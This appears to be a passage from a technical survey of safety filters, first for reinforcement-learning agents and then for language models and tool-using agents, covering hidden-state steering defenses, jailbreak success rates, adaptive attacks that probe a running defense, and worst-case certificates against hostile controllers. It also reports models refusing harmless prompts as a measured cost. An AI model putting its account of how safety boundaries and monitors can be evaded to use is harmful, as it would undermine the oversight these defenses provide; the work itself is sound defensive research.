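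In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of removing the filter. They trained a simulated agent to reach a goal among obstacles and tested it in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with a filter | Success without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | – | 51.4% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

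Without its filter, the filter-trained policy did worse than one that had never had a filter. The remedy was to add a penalty to the reward:

min(ḣ + αh, 0) + exp(−‖u_proposed − u_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

The first term measures how far the proposed action falls short of the barrier condition. The rest is zero if the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 as the correction grows. Training with these terms encourages the policy to propose safe actions itself.

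The penalty alone accounts for most of the improvement in the last column. The filter mainly prevented violations during training and sped up learning. It also helped when the agent's motion was noisy. In that setting, agents run without a filter succeeded 91.7% of the time after combined training and 87.6% after training with the penalty alone. Yang and colleagues used the combined method to train a humanoid robot that climbed real stairs 30 centimeters high with no filter running.

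Penalizing an agent for blocked actions doesn't always prepare it to act without the shield. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents trained with a shield did worse without it than an agent trained unshielded, even when they lost 100 points for each blocked action. This is possibly because the shield blocked actions well before any accident, so the agents never saw the connection. Another remedy, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), is to phase out the shield by applying it with a probability that falls over time. This lets the agent make mistakes, so it suits only cases where mistakes are tolerable. The policy never inherits the filter's guarantee, as *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out.

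### Exploring only where return is possible

A learner can also restrict where it goes. In safe Bayesian optimization, each trial starts afresh, but an agent in a Markov decision process has to continue from wherever its last action took it. Kim and colleagues describe two further requirements for such an agent. It must be able to reach a state without passing through unsafe ones (reachability) and then get back to a known safe set, again through safe states only (returnability).

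Suppose a planetary rover can drive down slopes of up to 30 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 20. It could drive into a crater with 25-degree walls and across the flat floor without damage, but it could never leave, so its exploration would end there. A learner that checks whether it can return from a place before going there, as GoOSE does, would stay out of the crater. This check requires prior knowledge of how the rover moves as well as a belief about the terrain.

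Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, replace the safe place with a safe policy. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that already meets the cost limit, perhaps one trained in a simulator. It learns a model of the system and tries a new policy, but only while

cost so far + γᵗ·Q(s, a) < d

Here Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a now and following the cautious policy afterward. It includes a penalty for the model's uncertainty. If the inequality fails, the cautious policy takes over for that step.

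With a cost limit of 25, a cost so far of 10 and no discounting, SOOPER allows an action with Q = 12. In unfamiliar territory, the uncertainty penalty might raise Q to 17, and the cautious policy would take over. Once the model has more data about that area, Q might fall to 13 and SOOPER would allow the action, so the region open to the new policy grows. The new policy trains inside the learned model, where an episode ends whenever the cautious policy would take over. The final reward is then a pessimistic estimate of the reward the cautious policy would go on to collect, so the new policy learns to avoid takeovers if it can safely do better. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* handles uncertainty by drawing several plausible models and requiring the policy to meet the limit under all of them.

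Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER satisfies the constraint in every training episode. The constraint limits expected cost, so an unlucky run can still exceed it. The proof assumes known Lipschitz constants, a truly safe starting policy and a known bound on the RKHS norm, which engineers cannot reliably supply. In practice, the researchers measured uncertainty by the disagreement among a group of neural networks. SOOPER kept its measured average cost within the limit on all five simulated tasks with altered dynamics. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to avoid tires, it also met the limit throughout training and roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward.

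### Inferring constraints from safe demonstrations

Sometimes nobody can write down the cost function, but demonstrations of safe behavior are available. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for inferring constraints from demonstrators when their individual goals are unknown. The method assumes that every demonstrated policy is safe and that each unknown cost is a weighted sum of known features.

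Let f(π) be the list of average discounted feature totals under policy π. If a cost has weights φ, its average total is φ·f(π), and the constraint is φ·f(π) ≤ d. Now take two safe policies, and flip a coin before each episode to choose between them, using the first with probability p. The feature averages of this mixture are p·f(π₁) + (1 − p)·f(π₂), so its average cost is

p·φ·f(π₁) + (1 − p)·φ·f(π₂) ≤ p·d + (1 − p)·d = d

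The mixture is safe whatever φ and d are, and the same argument holds for any number of policies and constraints. The feature averages of all such mixtures form the convex hull of the demonstrations' feature averages, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them. Any policy whose feature averages lie in the hull is also safe, because its cost depends only on its feature averages.

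For example, suppose the two features are seconds of tailgating and seconds of speeding per trip, without discounting. Driver A averages (8, 0), driver B (0, 6) and driver C (0, 0). The hull is a triangle whose sloping side lies on the line 3x + 4y = 24. A new policy that averages (4, 2) is inside the hull, because its averages are one-half of A's plus one-third of B's plus one-sixth of C's. The method therefore certifies the policy as safe, even if it drives differently from all three drivers.

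A policy at (5, 4) lies outside the hull. If the true rule is that the two features must total at most 10 seconds, this policy is safe. But the true rule could also be 3x + 4y ≤ 24, which all three drivers satisfy and the new policy breaks with a value of 31. The demonstrations fit both rules, so they cannot establish whether the policy is safe. Lindner and colleagues prove that the hull is the largest set anyone can certify as safe without further assumptions.

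The sides of the hull serve as constraints for training on a new task. In a driving simulator, the researchers inferred constraints from left and right turns at an intersection, then trained a policy to go straight. With about 200 demonstrations, the method produced safe policies that performed well. When the optimizer found no policy inside the hull, the car stopped before the intersection. Methods that instead inferred a reward from the demonstrations often produced policies that broke speed limits or followed too closely, probably because a penalty learned under one reward was too small under another. The demonstrations were synthetic, and the simulator supplied the features.

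### Safe on average, unsafe on a given trip

The hull guarantees only a policy's average behavior, not its behavior in any single episode. Driver A's average of 8 seconds could mean 8 seconds of tailgating on every trip, or 80 seconds on one trip in ten and none on the rest. Both patterns give the same point in the hull. The new policy at (4, 2) could likewise drive perfectly on most trips and very dangerously on a few.

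Mixing policies also requires choosing one policy at random and following it for the whole episode. If one safe policy passes a tree on the left and another passes it on the right, following either one is safe, but averaging their steering angles sends the car into the tree.

The exception is a cost that is never negative and has a limit of zero, because its average can be zero only if the cost is zero in practically every episode. A hull built from drivers whose true crash rate is zero would therefore exclude every policy that ever crashes. But recordings cannot establish that a crash rate is exactly zero, since a driver who crashes on 1% of trips has a 13% chance of completing 200 trips without a crash.

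Lindner and colleagues give a formula for how many recorded episodes the method needs when it has to estimate the averages. With two features, one constraint, three demonstrators and γ = 0.9, the formula gives about 4,100 episodes per demonstrator to keep the average cost within 0.1 of the limit with 95% confidence, and about 410,000 to keep it within 0.01.

More features also make it harder for the hull to fill the safe region. The hull has no volume unless there are more demonstrations than features. If the true safe region were a cube in 20 dimensions, the hull would match it only if the demonstrations included all of its roughly one million corners. Computing the hull also becomes infeasible as the number of features grows. For this reason, *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025), which applies the idea to language models, trains a classifier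 to draw the boundary instead.

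## Safe sets inside a language model's internal representations

Nobody can write a formula for harmful text, just as nobody could for the spilled candy, so some researchers have looked for the boundary between safe and unsafe among the vectors that a language model computes as it generates text. In this section, the failure set contains harmful responses, and the safe set contains the internal vectors that a learned boundary classifies as safe.

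### Text generation as a dynamical system

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, and every layer computes a vector for every token. Each of these hidden vectors has 1,536 numbers in the small model Qwen2-1.5B and 4,096 in Llama2-7B. The top layer's vector for the latest token determines the probability of each possible next token.

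In *Taming AI Bots* (2023), Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues described a language model's text generation as a discrete-time stochastic dynamical system. They argued that a skilled user can steer the model into any meaningful state with suitable prompts, and that designers can add safeguards similar to a robot's obstacle avoidance. In most of the methods built on this idea, the state is the latest token's hidden vector at one chosen layer, often the 20th, and each new token is a time step. The control is a small vector added to the hidden vector before the higher layers process it. This addition can change the next token without changing the model's weights.

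A language model's full state includes its current hidden vector and the vectors it stored for all the earlier tokens, so the state grows with the text. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, call using the full state exact but impractical, and keep only the single hidden vector. Two conversations with nearly the same vector at layer 20 can still continue differently because their stored vectors can differ, much as two cars at the same distance from a wall can have different speeds.

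A harmful response in a laboratory hurts nobody, so researchers can deliberately collect millions of unsafe vectors from a language model, which they can't do with a patient or a drone. They still need prior knowledge because the boundary also has to hold for prompts that attackers have not yet invented.

### Safe vectors as a polytope

SaP, short for Safety Polytope, is the method of Chen and colleagues. Its structural prior is that safe vectors lie inside a polytope, a region with flat sides. A small trained layer called the concept encoder turns the hidden vector into a list of features f, and the response counts as safe so far if

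φₖ·f ≤ ξₖ for every side k

where training sets the weights φₖ and thresholds ξₖ. If two feature vectors satisfy all these inequalities, so does any average of them. The designer therefore assumes that a blend of two safe feature vectors is also safe.

The convex-hull result for safe demonstrations inspired this design, as did evidence that language models represent many concepts as directions in their representation space. But the hull's guarantee does not apply to SaP, because Chen and colleagues fit the safe set's sides to examples labeled safe or unsafe instead of computing a hull. The resulting classifier can misclassify both safe and unsafe examples. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SaP lacks a rigorous theory.

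When a vector falls outside the polytope, the program takes a few gradient steps toward a nearby vector inside it. Chen and colleagues tested this on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, using nine attack methods that disguise a request or add text that makes the model more likely to comply. SaP reduced the attacks' average success rate from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B, and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed. However, SaP made Ministral-8B's output incoherent under many of the attacks, and a test that counts only harmful answers does not penalize this.

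*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) retested SaP on harmful behaviors absent from its training data. With SaP, the attack success rate on Ministral-8B was 23.9%, compared with 51.2% without a defense. On Llama2-7B it was 6.9%, slightly higher than the 6.1% without SaP. The two papers used different test sets, but the retest suggests that SaP's boundary partly reflects the specific behaviors in its training examples.

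### Filtering tokens with a text classifier

CBF-LLM, which Yuya Miyaoka and Masaki Inoue introduced in 2024, works on the text instead of the hidden vectors. Its prior is that a safety classifier's score for the text so far can act as a barrier. CBF-LLM restricts the next-token probabilities to keep that score from falling too quickly.

With discrete steps, the barrier condition takes the form

h(text with the new token) ≥ (1 − α)·h(text so far)

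If the current text scores 0.4 and α is 0.5, the new token is acceptable only if the longer text scores at least 0.2. The score can approach zero but never become negative. The condition applies to the text the user will read, so it does not depend on what a hidden vector means, but it does depend on the classifier being right about unfinished sentences. Tran and colleagues note that solving a constrained problem during decoding can slow generation considerably.

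### A curved barrier learned from labeled responses

Tran and colleagues' own method, BarrierSteer, again defines the safe set on hidden vectors but allows its boundary to curve. Its prior is that a smooth function separates safe vectors from unsafe ones, and it learns this function from labeled responses. They train four small neural networks, b₁ to b₄, each with five layers. Training penalizes the networks if any of their four outputs is negative for a safe vector, or if none is clearly negative for an unsafe vector.

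The labels come from a classifier that rates whole responses. If a response is harmful, every vector from it counts as unsafe, including those for a polite opening such as "Sure, I can help". This turns a few hundred harmful requests into about 2.75 million labeled vectors per model. So the networks learn to predict how a response will end, as a reachability method does.

The neural barriers for robots had a further training term, which penalized states where no action could satisfy the barrier condition. BarrierSteer has no such term because it assumes the simplest possible model of motion,

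ḣ = u

where h is now the hidden vector and u is the control. In this model, the program can move the vector in any direction by any amount, so it can satisfy the condition wherever the barrier has a nonzero slope.

If any b is negative at the new vector hₜ, the program looks for the movement u closest to the model's own movement hₜ − hₜ₋₁ that satisfies

∇b(hₜ)·u ≥ −α·b(hₜ)

and replaces hₜ with hₜ₋₁ + u. Suppose there is one barrier with a constant slope of 1, and α is 0.1. If b was 1 at the previous token and is −2 now, the program must replace the drop of 3 with a rise of at least 0.2. The corrected vector has b = 1.2 and is back in the safe set. If b was already −2 at the previous token, perhaps because the request itself was harmful, the same rule gives b = −1.8, which is still outside.

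In the model that the BarrierSteer theorem assumes, one correction reduces the violation to at most e^(−α) of its previous size, so with α = 0.1 it removes at least 9.5%. Tran and colleagues state that the corrected vector may still be outside the safe set.

The language model computes the next hidden vector from the new token and everything it has stored. The equation ḣ = u does not describe this computation, so the theorem also does not predict that vector, and BarrierSteer checks again at the next token.

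Designers can train barriers for different kinds of harm separately and combine them with the formula

B = −(1/κ)·ln( Σ e^(−κ·bₖ) )

which is never larger than the smallest bₖ. If B is non-negative, so is every barrier. Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers on topics such as cyberattacks and hate speech. A single barrier reduced Qwen2-1.5B's rate of harmful responses from 22.8% to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%.

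The experiment sets κ to 0.01, which makes the formula extremely conservative. B can then be non-negative only if the 14 values average at least ln(14)/0.01, about 264. Unless the networks produce such large values, the combined safe set described by the theorem is empty, and the program only pushes vectors away from unsafe regions. The experiment is good evidence that this push reduces harmful responses, but it provides little evidence about whether the program can keep vectors inside a safe set.

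### Known attacks and adaptive attacks

Tran and colleagues trained BarrierSteer on 320 harmful behaviors from HarmBench and tested it on 80 others. The known attacks in the table come from nine methods that also supplied the training data. The adaptive attack, used only in testing, searches for prompts that work while the defense is running. The last two columns show how often the model refused harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Each cell gives the figure without BarrierSteer, then with it.

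| Model | Known attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless prompts refused | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

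On Gemma-2-9B, the defense's perfect record against known attacks is almost no evidence that it can stop an attacker who can probe it. The adaptive attack's success rate fell from 70% to 53%, but even that drop is doubtful because the standard deviation across runs was 23 percentage points. At the six other steering strengths that Tran and colleagues tried, the adaptive attack succeeded between 64% and 73% of the time. The improvement on Llama2-7B is much larger and more consistent.

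The strength α also differs between rows. Tran and colleagues give it as 0.01, but in their comparison of strengths, only Qwen's results match that value, while those for Gemma, Ministral and Llama match α = 0.1. With α = 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded on Gemma 73% of the time, slightly more often than with no defense. With α = 0.1, Qwen refused 60% of the harmless prompts. A user would therefore have to tune α for each model, and the workable range can be narrow. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 on Ministral increased refusals of harmless prompts from 21% to 68% and reduced GSM8K accuracy from 63% to 10%.

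The fall in Qwen's GSM8K score has another cause. Accuracy was just as low at a tenth of the steering strength, and three other methods that edit layer 20, including SaP, produced almost the same fall. Qwen's MMLU score stayed at 55.7% throughout, so a designer who checked only general knowledge would have missed the fall in GSM8K.

BarrierSteer calculates its correction with a formula, so each corrected token takes an extra 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 191 milliseconds for SaP's gradient search. The direction of the correction also matters. When Tran and colleagues used the same barriers only to decide when to apply a fixed push, known attacks on Gemma still succeeded 12.5% to 18.2% of the time.

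### Harmful endings and backward reachable tubes

Karnik and Bansal's method, BRT-Align, applies reachability analysis to the hidden vectors. Its prior is that harmful completions have a backward reachable tube, a region of earlier vectors that lead to them, and that a neural network can learn where this region is. A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets estimates the probability that the text so far is offensive, and the margin is 0.5 minus that probability. The method then uses the discounted safety Bellman equation to train a network that predicts, from a single vector, the lowest margin that the rest of the response will reach.

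Karnik and Bansal train the network on unsteered responses, so it estimates what happens without intervention, not whether failure is unavoidable. For the braking car, the equivalent would be marking every state from which the car crashes if the driver never brakes. The learned region is useful as a warning, but steering may easily prevent failure from a vector inside it.

They also assume greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token, so each prompt has exactly one continuation. Many chatbots instead sample tokens according to their probabilities. If a model gives a calm reply a probability of 60% and an insult 40%, greedy decoding always produces the calm reply. The value function can then mark the prompt as safe, even though sampling would produce the insult 40% of the time.

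The program changes the vector only when the estimated value falls below a threshold. It then samples small changes and applies the one with the highest estimated value. Karnik and Bansal also tested a simpler version, which trains the network to predict the margin at the end of the response.

As a monitor on Llama2-7B, the Bellman version correctly identified 98.5% of unsafe responses and 75% of safe ones. It typically raised its first correct alarm around the 10th token. If one response in ten is unsafe, roughly the rate for this model, about 70% of alarms would be false. Stopping the model at every alarm would therefore block many harmless answers, while a gentle correction would disrupt them less.

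Karnik and Bansal tested steering on prompts that had produced unsafe responses without it. The Bellman version made 85% of the responses safe on Qwen2-1.5B, 73% on Llama2-7B, 69% on Ministral-8B, 67% on gpt-oss-20b and 54% on Falcon-7B, while SaP made between 12% and 40% safe. BRT-Align's responses were usually less relevant to the prompt. In one example, Llama2-7B had begun to describe a sexual assault, and the steered output became a request to imagine being in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm".

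The experiment uses the same offensive-language classifier to define failure and to measure success. It therefore shows that the program can raise the score it was built to raise, but not whether a person would find the text harmless. On one test set of 3,000 prompts written as harmful instructions, the classifier rated between 96% and 99.6% of responses safe even without steering. Some of these may have been refusals, but a polite, accurate answer to a dangerous question could also be rated safe because it contains no offensive language.

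BarrierSteer has a milder form of this problem. The HarmBench classifier both labeled its training responses and scored its test responses, but it checks for harmful assistance, not just rude language. Karnik and Bansal leave adaptive attackers to future work.

### Theorems about an idealized transformer

A separate line of work starts from the equations of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Many neural networks compute each layer's vector by adding a change to the previous layer's vector:

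z(k + 1) = z(k) + change computed from z(k)

*Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) compares a network's layers to the many small steps a computer takes to simulate a differential equation. If the network has many layers and each changes the vectors only slightly, it behaves approximately like a system in continuous time. Time in this model is depth in the network, so the vectors move from the first layer to the last within a single pass.

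In 2025 Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Paulo Tabuada used this model to build a barrier from a toxicity classifier. The classifier scores the last token's vector, and the barrier h is a threshold minus that score. The control acts on the first token's vector, which influences the last token's rate of change through attention, the mechanism by which tokens affect one another. One therefore has to differentiate h twice before the control appears, as with the car's distance to the wall. They proved that, at any given state, almost every choice of attention weights lets the control influence the last token in every direction. Where the classifier also has a nonzero slope, some control always satisfies the barrier condition.

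*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) stresses that "almost every" has a precise and limited meaning. At each state, the bad weights have a total volume of zero, but they can differ from state to state. Suppose control fails whenever a weight w equals a state y, with both between 0 and 1. For any given y, only one value of w is bad, yet every possible w fails at the state y = w. Anyone relying on the theorem for a particular model therefore has to check that model's weights over the whole region in which it will operate.

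An ordinary barrier lets the score come arbitrarily close to the toxicity threshold. Singh and colleagues add a margin ε with a barrier Lyapunov function, such as

V(h) = ln( h/(h − ε) )

With ε = 0.1, V is about 0.4 at h = 0.3 and about 2.4 at h = 0.11, and it grows without limit as h approaches 0.1. The controller keeps V from growing too large and pushes h back toward a chosen level h_c whenever h falls below that level. The theorem guarantees that h never falls below the smaller of its starting value and h_c. With a toxicity threshold of 0.5 and h_c = 0.3, a system that starts at h = 0.35 keeps its toxicity score at or below 0.2. The guarantee covers a system that starts below h_c only if the system is already moving away from the boundary fast enough.

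Singh and colleagues tested the controller on a transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle. In 150 trials, the median closest approach to the toxicity boundary was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the ordinary barrier. No trial crossed the boundary, but two crossed the margin of 0.1, even though the theorem rules this out. They suspect this happened because the simulation updates the control at intervals, whereas the theorem assumes continuous updates. The extra distance required about 56 times as much control effort. When they added an adversarial disturbance of size 0.1 to the control, the system crossed the boundary in 18% of trials, compared with 55% for the ordinary barrier.

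The theorems omit several features of real language models:

- a fixed number of separate layers
- causal masking, which stops a token from using later ones
- random sampling of the next token
- any limit on the size of the control

Singh and colleagues also require the classifier to be smooth and to have a nonzero slope. On a closed surface like the circle, every smooth classifier has a highest and a lowest point where the slope is zero, so the guarantee always excludes some states. Near those points, the required control can become arbitrarily large. They make no claims about deployed language models.

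### From a safe vector to harmless text

All methods that edit hidden vectors rely on the inference that the text will be harmless if the vector is in the learned set. Tran and colleagues say this inference can fail because the layers after the edit, and the choice of tokens, can still turn a vector that looks safe into unsafe text. They conclude that BarrierSteer has no worst-case guarantee for text.

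Lutkus and colleagues' bound for latent barriers cannot close this gap, because nobody knows how far the vectors' actual motion differs from the assumed motion, or exactly which vectors lead to harmful text. Checking the whole space is infeasible, since even two values for each of the 1,536 coordinates in Qwen2-1.5B's vectors give about 10⁴⁶² combinations. A robot's designer can at least measure the distance to a wall, but checking a language model's vectors would also require a correct definition of harmful text.

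Chen and colleagues found that detecting unsafe inputs accurately does not ensure effective steering. On Llama2-7B, an ordinary neural classifier identified unsafe inputs with 97% accuracy, compared with 91% for SaP's polytope, but steering with the polytope defended the model better. This is probably because steering creates vectors unlike any in the training data. A search for a higher safety score can find a vector that the classifier wrongly scores as safe but that doesn't change what the model writes, and a more flexible classifier may allow more such vectors.

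An outside attacker can exploit the same weakness. To succeed, an adaptive attack must either keep the vector outside the learned safe set despite the steering or produce harmful text from a vector inside it, and BarrierSteer's theorem rules out neither. Some harms also cannot be detected from any single vector, such as a dangerous procedure that a user assembles from harmless-looking answers in separate conversations.

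Recent work suggests that the boundary between safe and unsafe vectors may have a simple shape. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) passed the hidden vectors through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each vector with a small number of active features, and then trained a separate polytope for each of 14 categories of harm. On Qwen3.5-9B, polytopes with two flat sides worked best for 12 categories, with accuracies mostly between 95% and 99%. The best number of sides had ranged from 5 to 25 on the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, with random starting directions and no autoencoder.

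Uehara and colleagues also tried cones, which suit a category whose unsafe vectors spread out around one direction. In 12 of 13 categories, a cone that started from the autoencoder's directions was more accurate than one that started from ordinary clusters, while polytopes showed no clear benefit. This supports the belief behind SaP that a few directions capture much of what distinguishes harmful text, although a flat-sided shape may not be the best way to use them.

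The test examples came from the same dataset as the training examples and included no attacks. A simple boundary that fits ordinary harmful text can still misclassify harmful text that someone has optimized to cross it. Small error rates also add up across categories. If each of 14 detectors independently raised a false alarm on 2% of harmless responses, about a quarter of harmless responses would trigger at least one.

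Hidden-state monitors avoid part of the problem because they read the model's vectors without changing them, so they don't push the vectors into unfamiliar regions. When a monitor raises an alarm, the system can stop the response, which is the equivalent of parking the car. Tran and colleagues cite recent work in which such monitors performed well enough for production use on frontier models, the most capable ones. But they tested BarrierSteer's steering only on open models with at most about 9 billion parameters, and they say it is not ready for production. A monitor still needs a classifier that recognizes harmful responses early, including those that attackers have designed to look safe.

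## Safety certificates for agents that call tools

The methods in the previous section evaluate the text that a language model writes. If the model can also call tools, such as an email program, a payment service or a command line, its text may not show whether an action is harmful. The same command to delete a folder can be routine cleanup in one directory but destroy important data in another. Researchers working on such agents therefore define the failure set by outcomes, such as an overdrawn account, a collision or a deleted database.

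### A learned filter that judges consequences

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter of this kind called ReGuard. For a shopping agent, the margin to failure is the user's budget minus the cart total. For a driving agent, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The safe set contains the situations from which the agent can still avoid failure. A safety value function defines this set, and ReGuard estimates that function from the text the agent reads.

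ReGuard is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. During training, which uses the discounted safety Bellman equation, a simulator carries out each action and returns the true margin. The trained model assigns a safety value to every possible next token. These values provide both a monitor, which flags a proposed action if its value is not positive, and a recovery policy, which replaces it with a safer one. Most guardrails for language models can only refuse, but a fast car may crash if a refusal leaves it without a steering command.

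In the driving test, the program reads a description of a simulated car's position, heading and surroundings, and chooses at each step to steer left, steer right or go straight. The table shows the results when each policy drove the whole way. The "single actions" policy learned from another language model's judgments of one action at a time.

| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
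| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on verdicts about single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard did much better than general-purpose models many times its size, and not much worse than a filter with exact positions. Its monitor is less reliable. It detected only 56% of the actions that would have led to a failure, because it overestimated how well the recovery policy could rescue the car.

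Pandya and colleagues also trained a monitor to predict only whether the next action would immediately cause a crash. Adding a good recovery policy to this monitor hardly raised the success rate because, as in the braking car example, the alarm often came when a crash was already unavoidable.

The shopping agent had to bring a cart under $50 by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without any special training. The model that ReGuard started from succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to show much, because seven successes give a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 99.7% for the true success rate.

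Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a simulator with reliable safety outcomes, which many kinds of agents lack. A shopping cart is easy to simulate, but a company's cloud services, customers and banks are hard. The definition of failure is also fixed during training. ReGuard's value function is a trained network, so it provides no bound on the probability of failure.

### Reducing a transcript to a list of facts

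In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) provide such a bound using only logs of past tool calls, without a simulator. They treat the language model as an unknown controller that its owner may replace every few months, so they model only the software around it.

An agent's natural state is its whole transcript, which keeps growing. Baheri and Wei use predicate abstraction to replace it with a few true-or-false facts, called predicates, that an engineer chooses, such as "the agent is in a protected directory" and "a human has confirmed the change". Four predicates give at most 2⁴ = 16 abstract states, however long the transcript becomes. The engineer also sorts tool calls into a finite list of types. If a call's effect depends on one of its arguments, such as a file path, either the call type or the predicates must record that argument.

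The method requires four assumptions about this simplified system:

- Once the abstract state and the call are known, the rest of the transcript does not affect the probabilities of the next state. This is the Markov property.
- Unsafe states are permanent, so nothing the agent does later can undo the harm.
- A special action, HALT, hands control to a human and always ends the task safely.
- The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever model made it.

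A filter then lists the permitted calls for each abstract state, always including HALT. The language model can propose any call, but only permitted calls run. In the experiments with language models, the filter blocks a forbidden call and prompts the model for another, then halts the task if it blocks four calls in a row.

### From logged calls to a worst-case risk

For each pair of abstract state and call, the engineer lists the k states that could follow. This list is a structural prior because it specifies which outcomes are possible. The program estimates the probability of each outcome from the logs.

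The estimates need error bounds, but ordinary formulas for a fixed sample size don't apply directly because an agent chooses its calls in response to earlier outcomes, which makes the number of samples for each pair depend on the data. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a number n for each pair before looking at the logs. The program uses the first n recorded outcomes and discards the rest. If a pair has fewer than n, the program allows any probabilities over the list of possible outcomes.

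Otherwise, the program considers every probability distribution whose total absolute difference from the observed frequencies is at most

β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2^k − 2)·R/δ ) )

Here R is the number of pairs with uncertain outcomes, and δ is the permitted probability that any of these sets fails to contain the true probabilities. The formula follows from a bound on each group of outcomes: the chance of underestimating the group's probability by β/2 or more is at most e^(−nβ²/2). Each pair has 2^k − 2 groups to check, leaving out the empty group and the group of all outcomes. Setting the sum of these bounds over all groups and all R pairs equal to δ and solving for β gives the formula.

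With n = 1,000, k = 4, R = 100 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(28,000), or about 10.24, and β is about 0.14. The true distribution may therefore differ from the observed one by a shift of up to 0.07 of the total probability from some outcomes to others.

The program now works backward from the end of the task, as in reachability analysis. Let Vⱼ(s) be the worst-case probability of harm within j more calls from state s. It is 1 in unsafe states and 0 after HALT. With no calls left, it is 0 in every other state too. For each additional call,

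Vⱼ(s) = max over permitted calls a, and over distributions q in the set for (s, a), of Σ q(s′)·Vⱼ₋₁(s′)

This calculation assumes that the agent takes the worst permitted action, because nothing guarantees that it will choose a safer one. It also assumes the most harmful probabilities consistent with the logs. Reachability analysis instead assumes the best action, because it tests whether a good controller could avoid failure.

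Suppose a call could destroy a database but did no damage in 1,000 logged uses. With β = 0.14, the worst case in the program is still a 7% chance of destruction per call. Over ten calls, the worst-case risk rises to about 52%. To permit the call within a 5% risk budget for a ten-step task, the engineer would need about 196,000 harmless uses in the logs, so in practice the filter would usually forbid it.

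The program builds the filter by first permitting every call in every state, then forbidding one call in one state at a time until the worst-case risk from the starting state is within the budget. It prefers removals that greatly reduce risk and barely hinder a competent agent. The search always succeeds because a filter that permits only HALT meets any budget, but an agent can do nothing useful under that filter.

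The theorem gives V_T(s₀) as an upper bound on the probability that a controller behind the filter causes harm, where T is the maximum number of calls and s₀ is the starting state. With probability at least 1 − δ over the collection of the logs, the bound holds for every controller at once, including one that uses its whole transcript, acts at random or tries to cause harm. The owner can therefore replace the language model without recomputing anything.

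Earlier shields also cover every policy that obeys them. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a stronger result in one respect, because its shield permits every policy that is safe under the learned model, whereas Baheri and Wei's search may forbid more than necessary. Their contribution is a method that can use logs from an agent somebody else controls, while the earlier method collects a set number of samples per pair from a simulator.

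### Tests on a grid and in a file system

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a 7-by-7 grid with an unsafe block in the middle, where moves sometimes slip. They knew the probabilities, so they could calculate the true worst-case risk. Without a filter, the worst controller almost always reached the unsafe block within 16 moves. A filter built from 12,000 logged episodes, with a risk budget of 10%, had a certified risk of 7.2% and a true worst-case risk of 0.9%. They repeated the process with 100 new datasets at each of two sizes, and the true risk stayed below the certified risk every time.

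This caution made the filter more restrictive. The filter for 12,000 episodes blocked 50.5% of the possible combinations of state and move. It would have blocked 25.5% if the program could have used all the samples instead of discarding those beyond n.

In the second test, an agent had to make an authorized change to files in a production directory. It could cause harm by giving itself access before getting confirmation and then writing or deleting files, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending a message. Baheri and Wei built five filters from logs of 4,000 episodes in which a competent scripted agent never did either. They tested each filter with a controller that was trying to cause harm.

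| Filter | Certified risk | Harm by a hostile controller | Combinations forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats logged frequencies as exact | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the logged agent | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids anything seen fewer than 10 times | None | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0 | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei | 0 | 0% | 4.2% |

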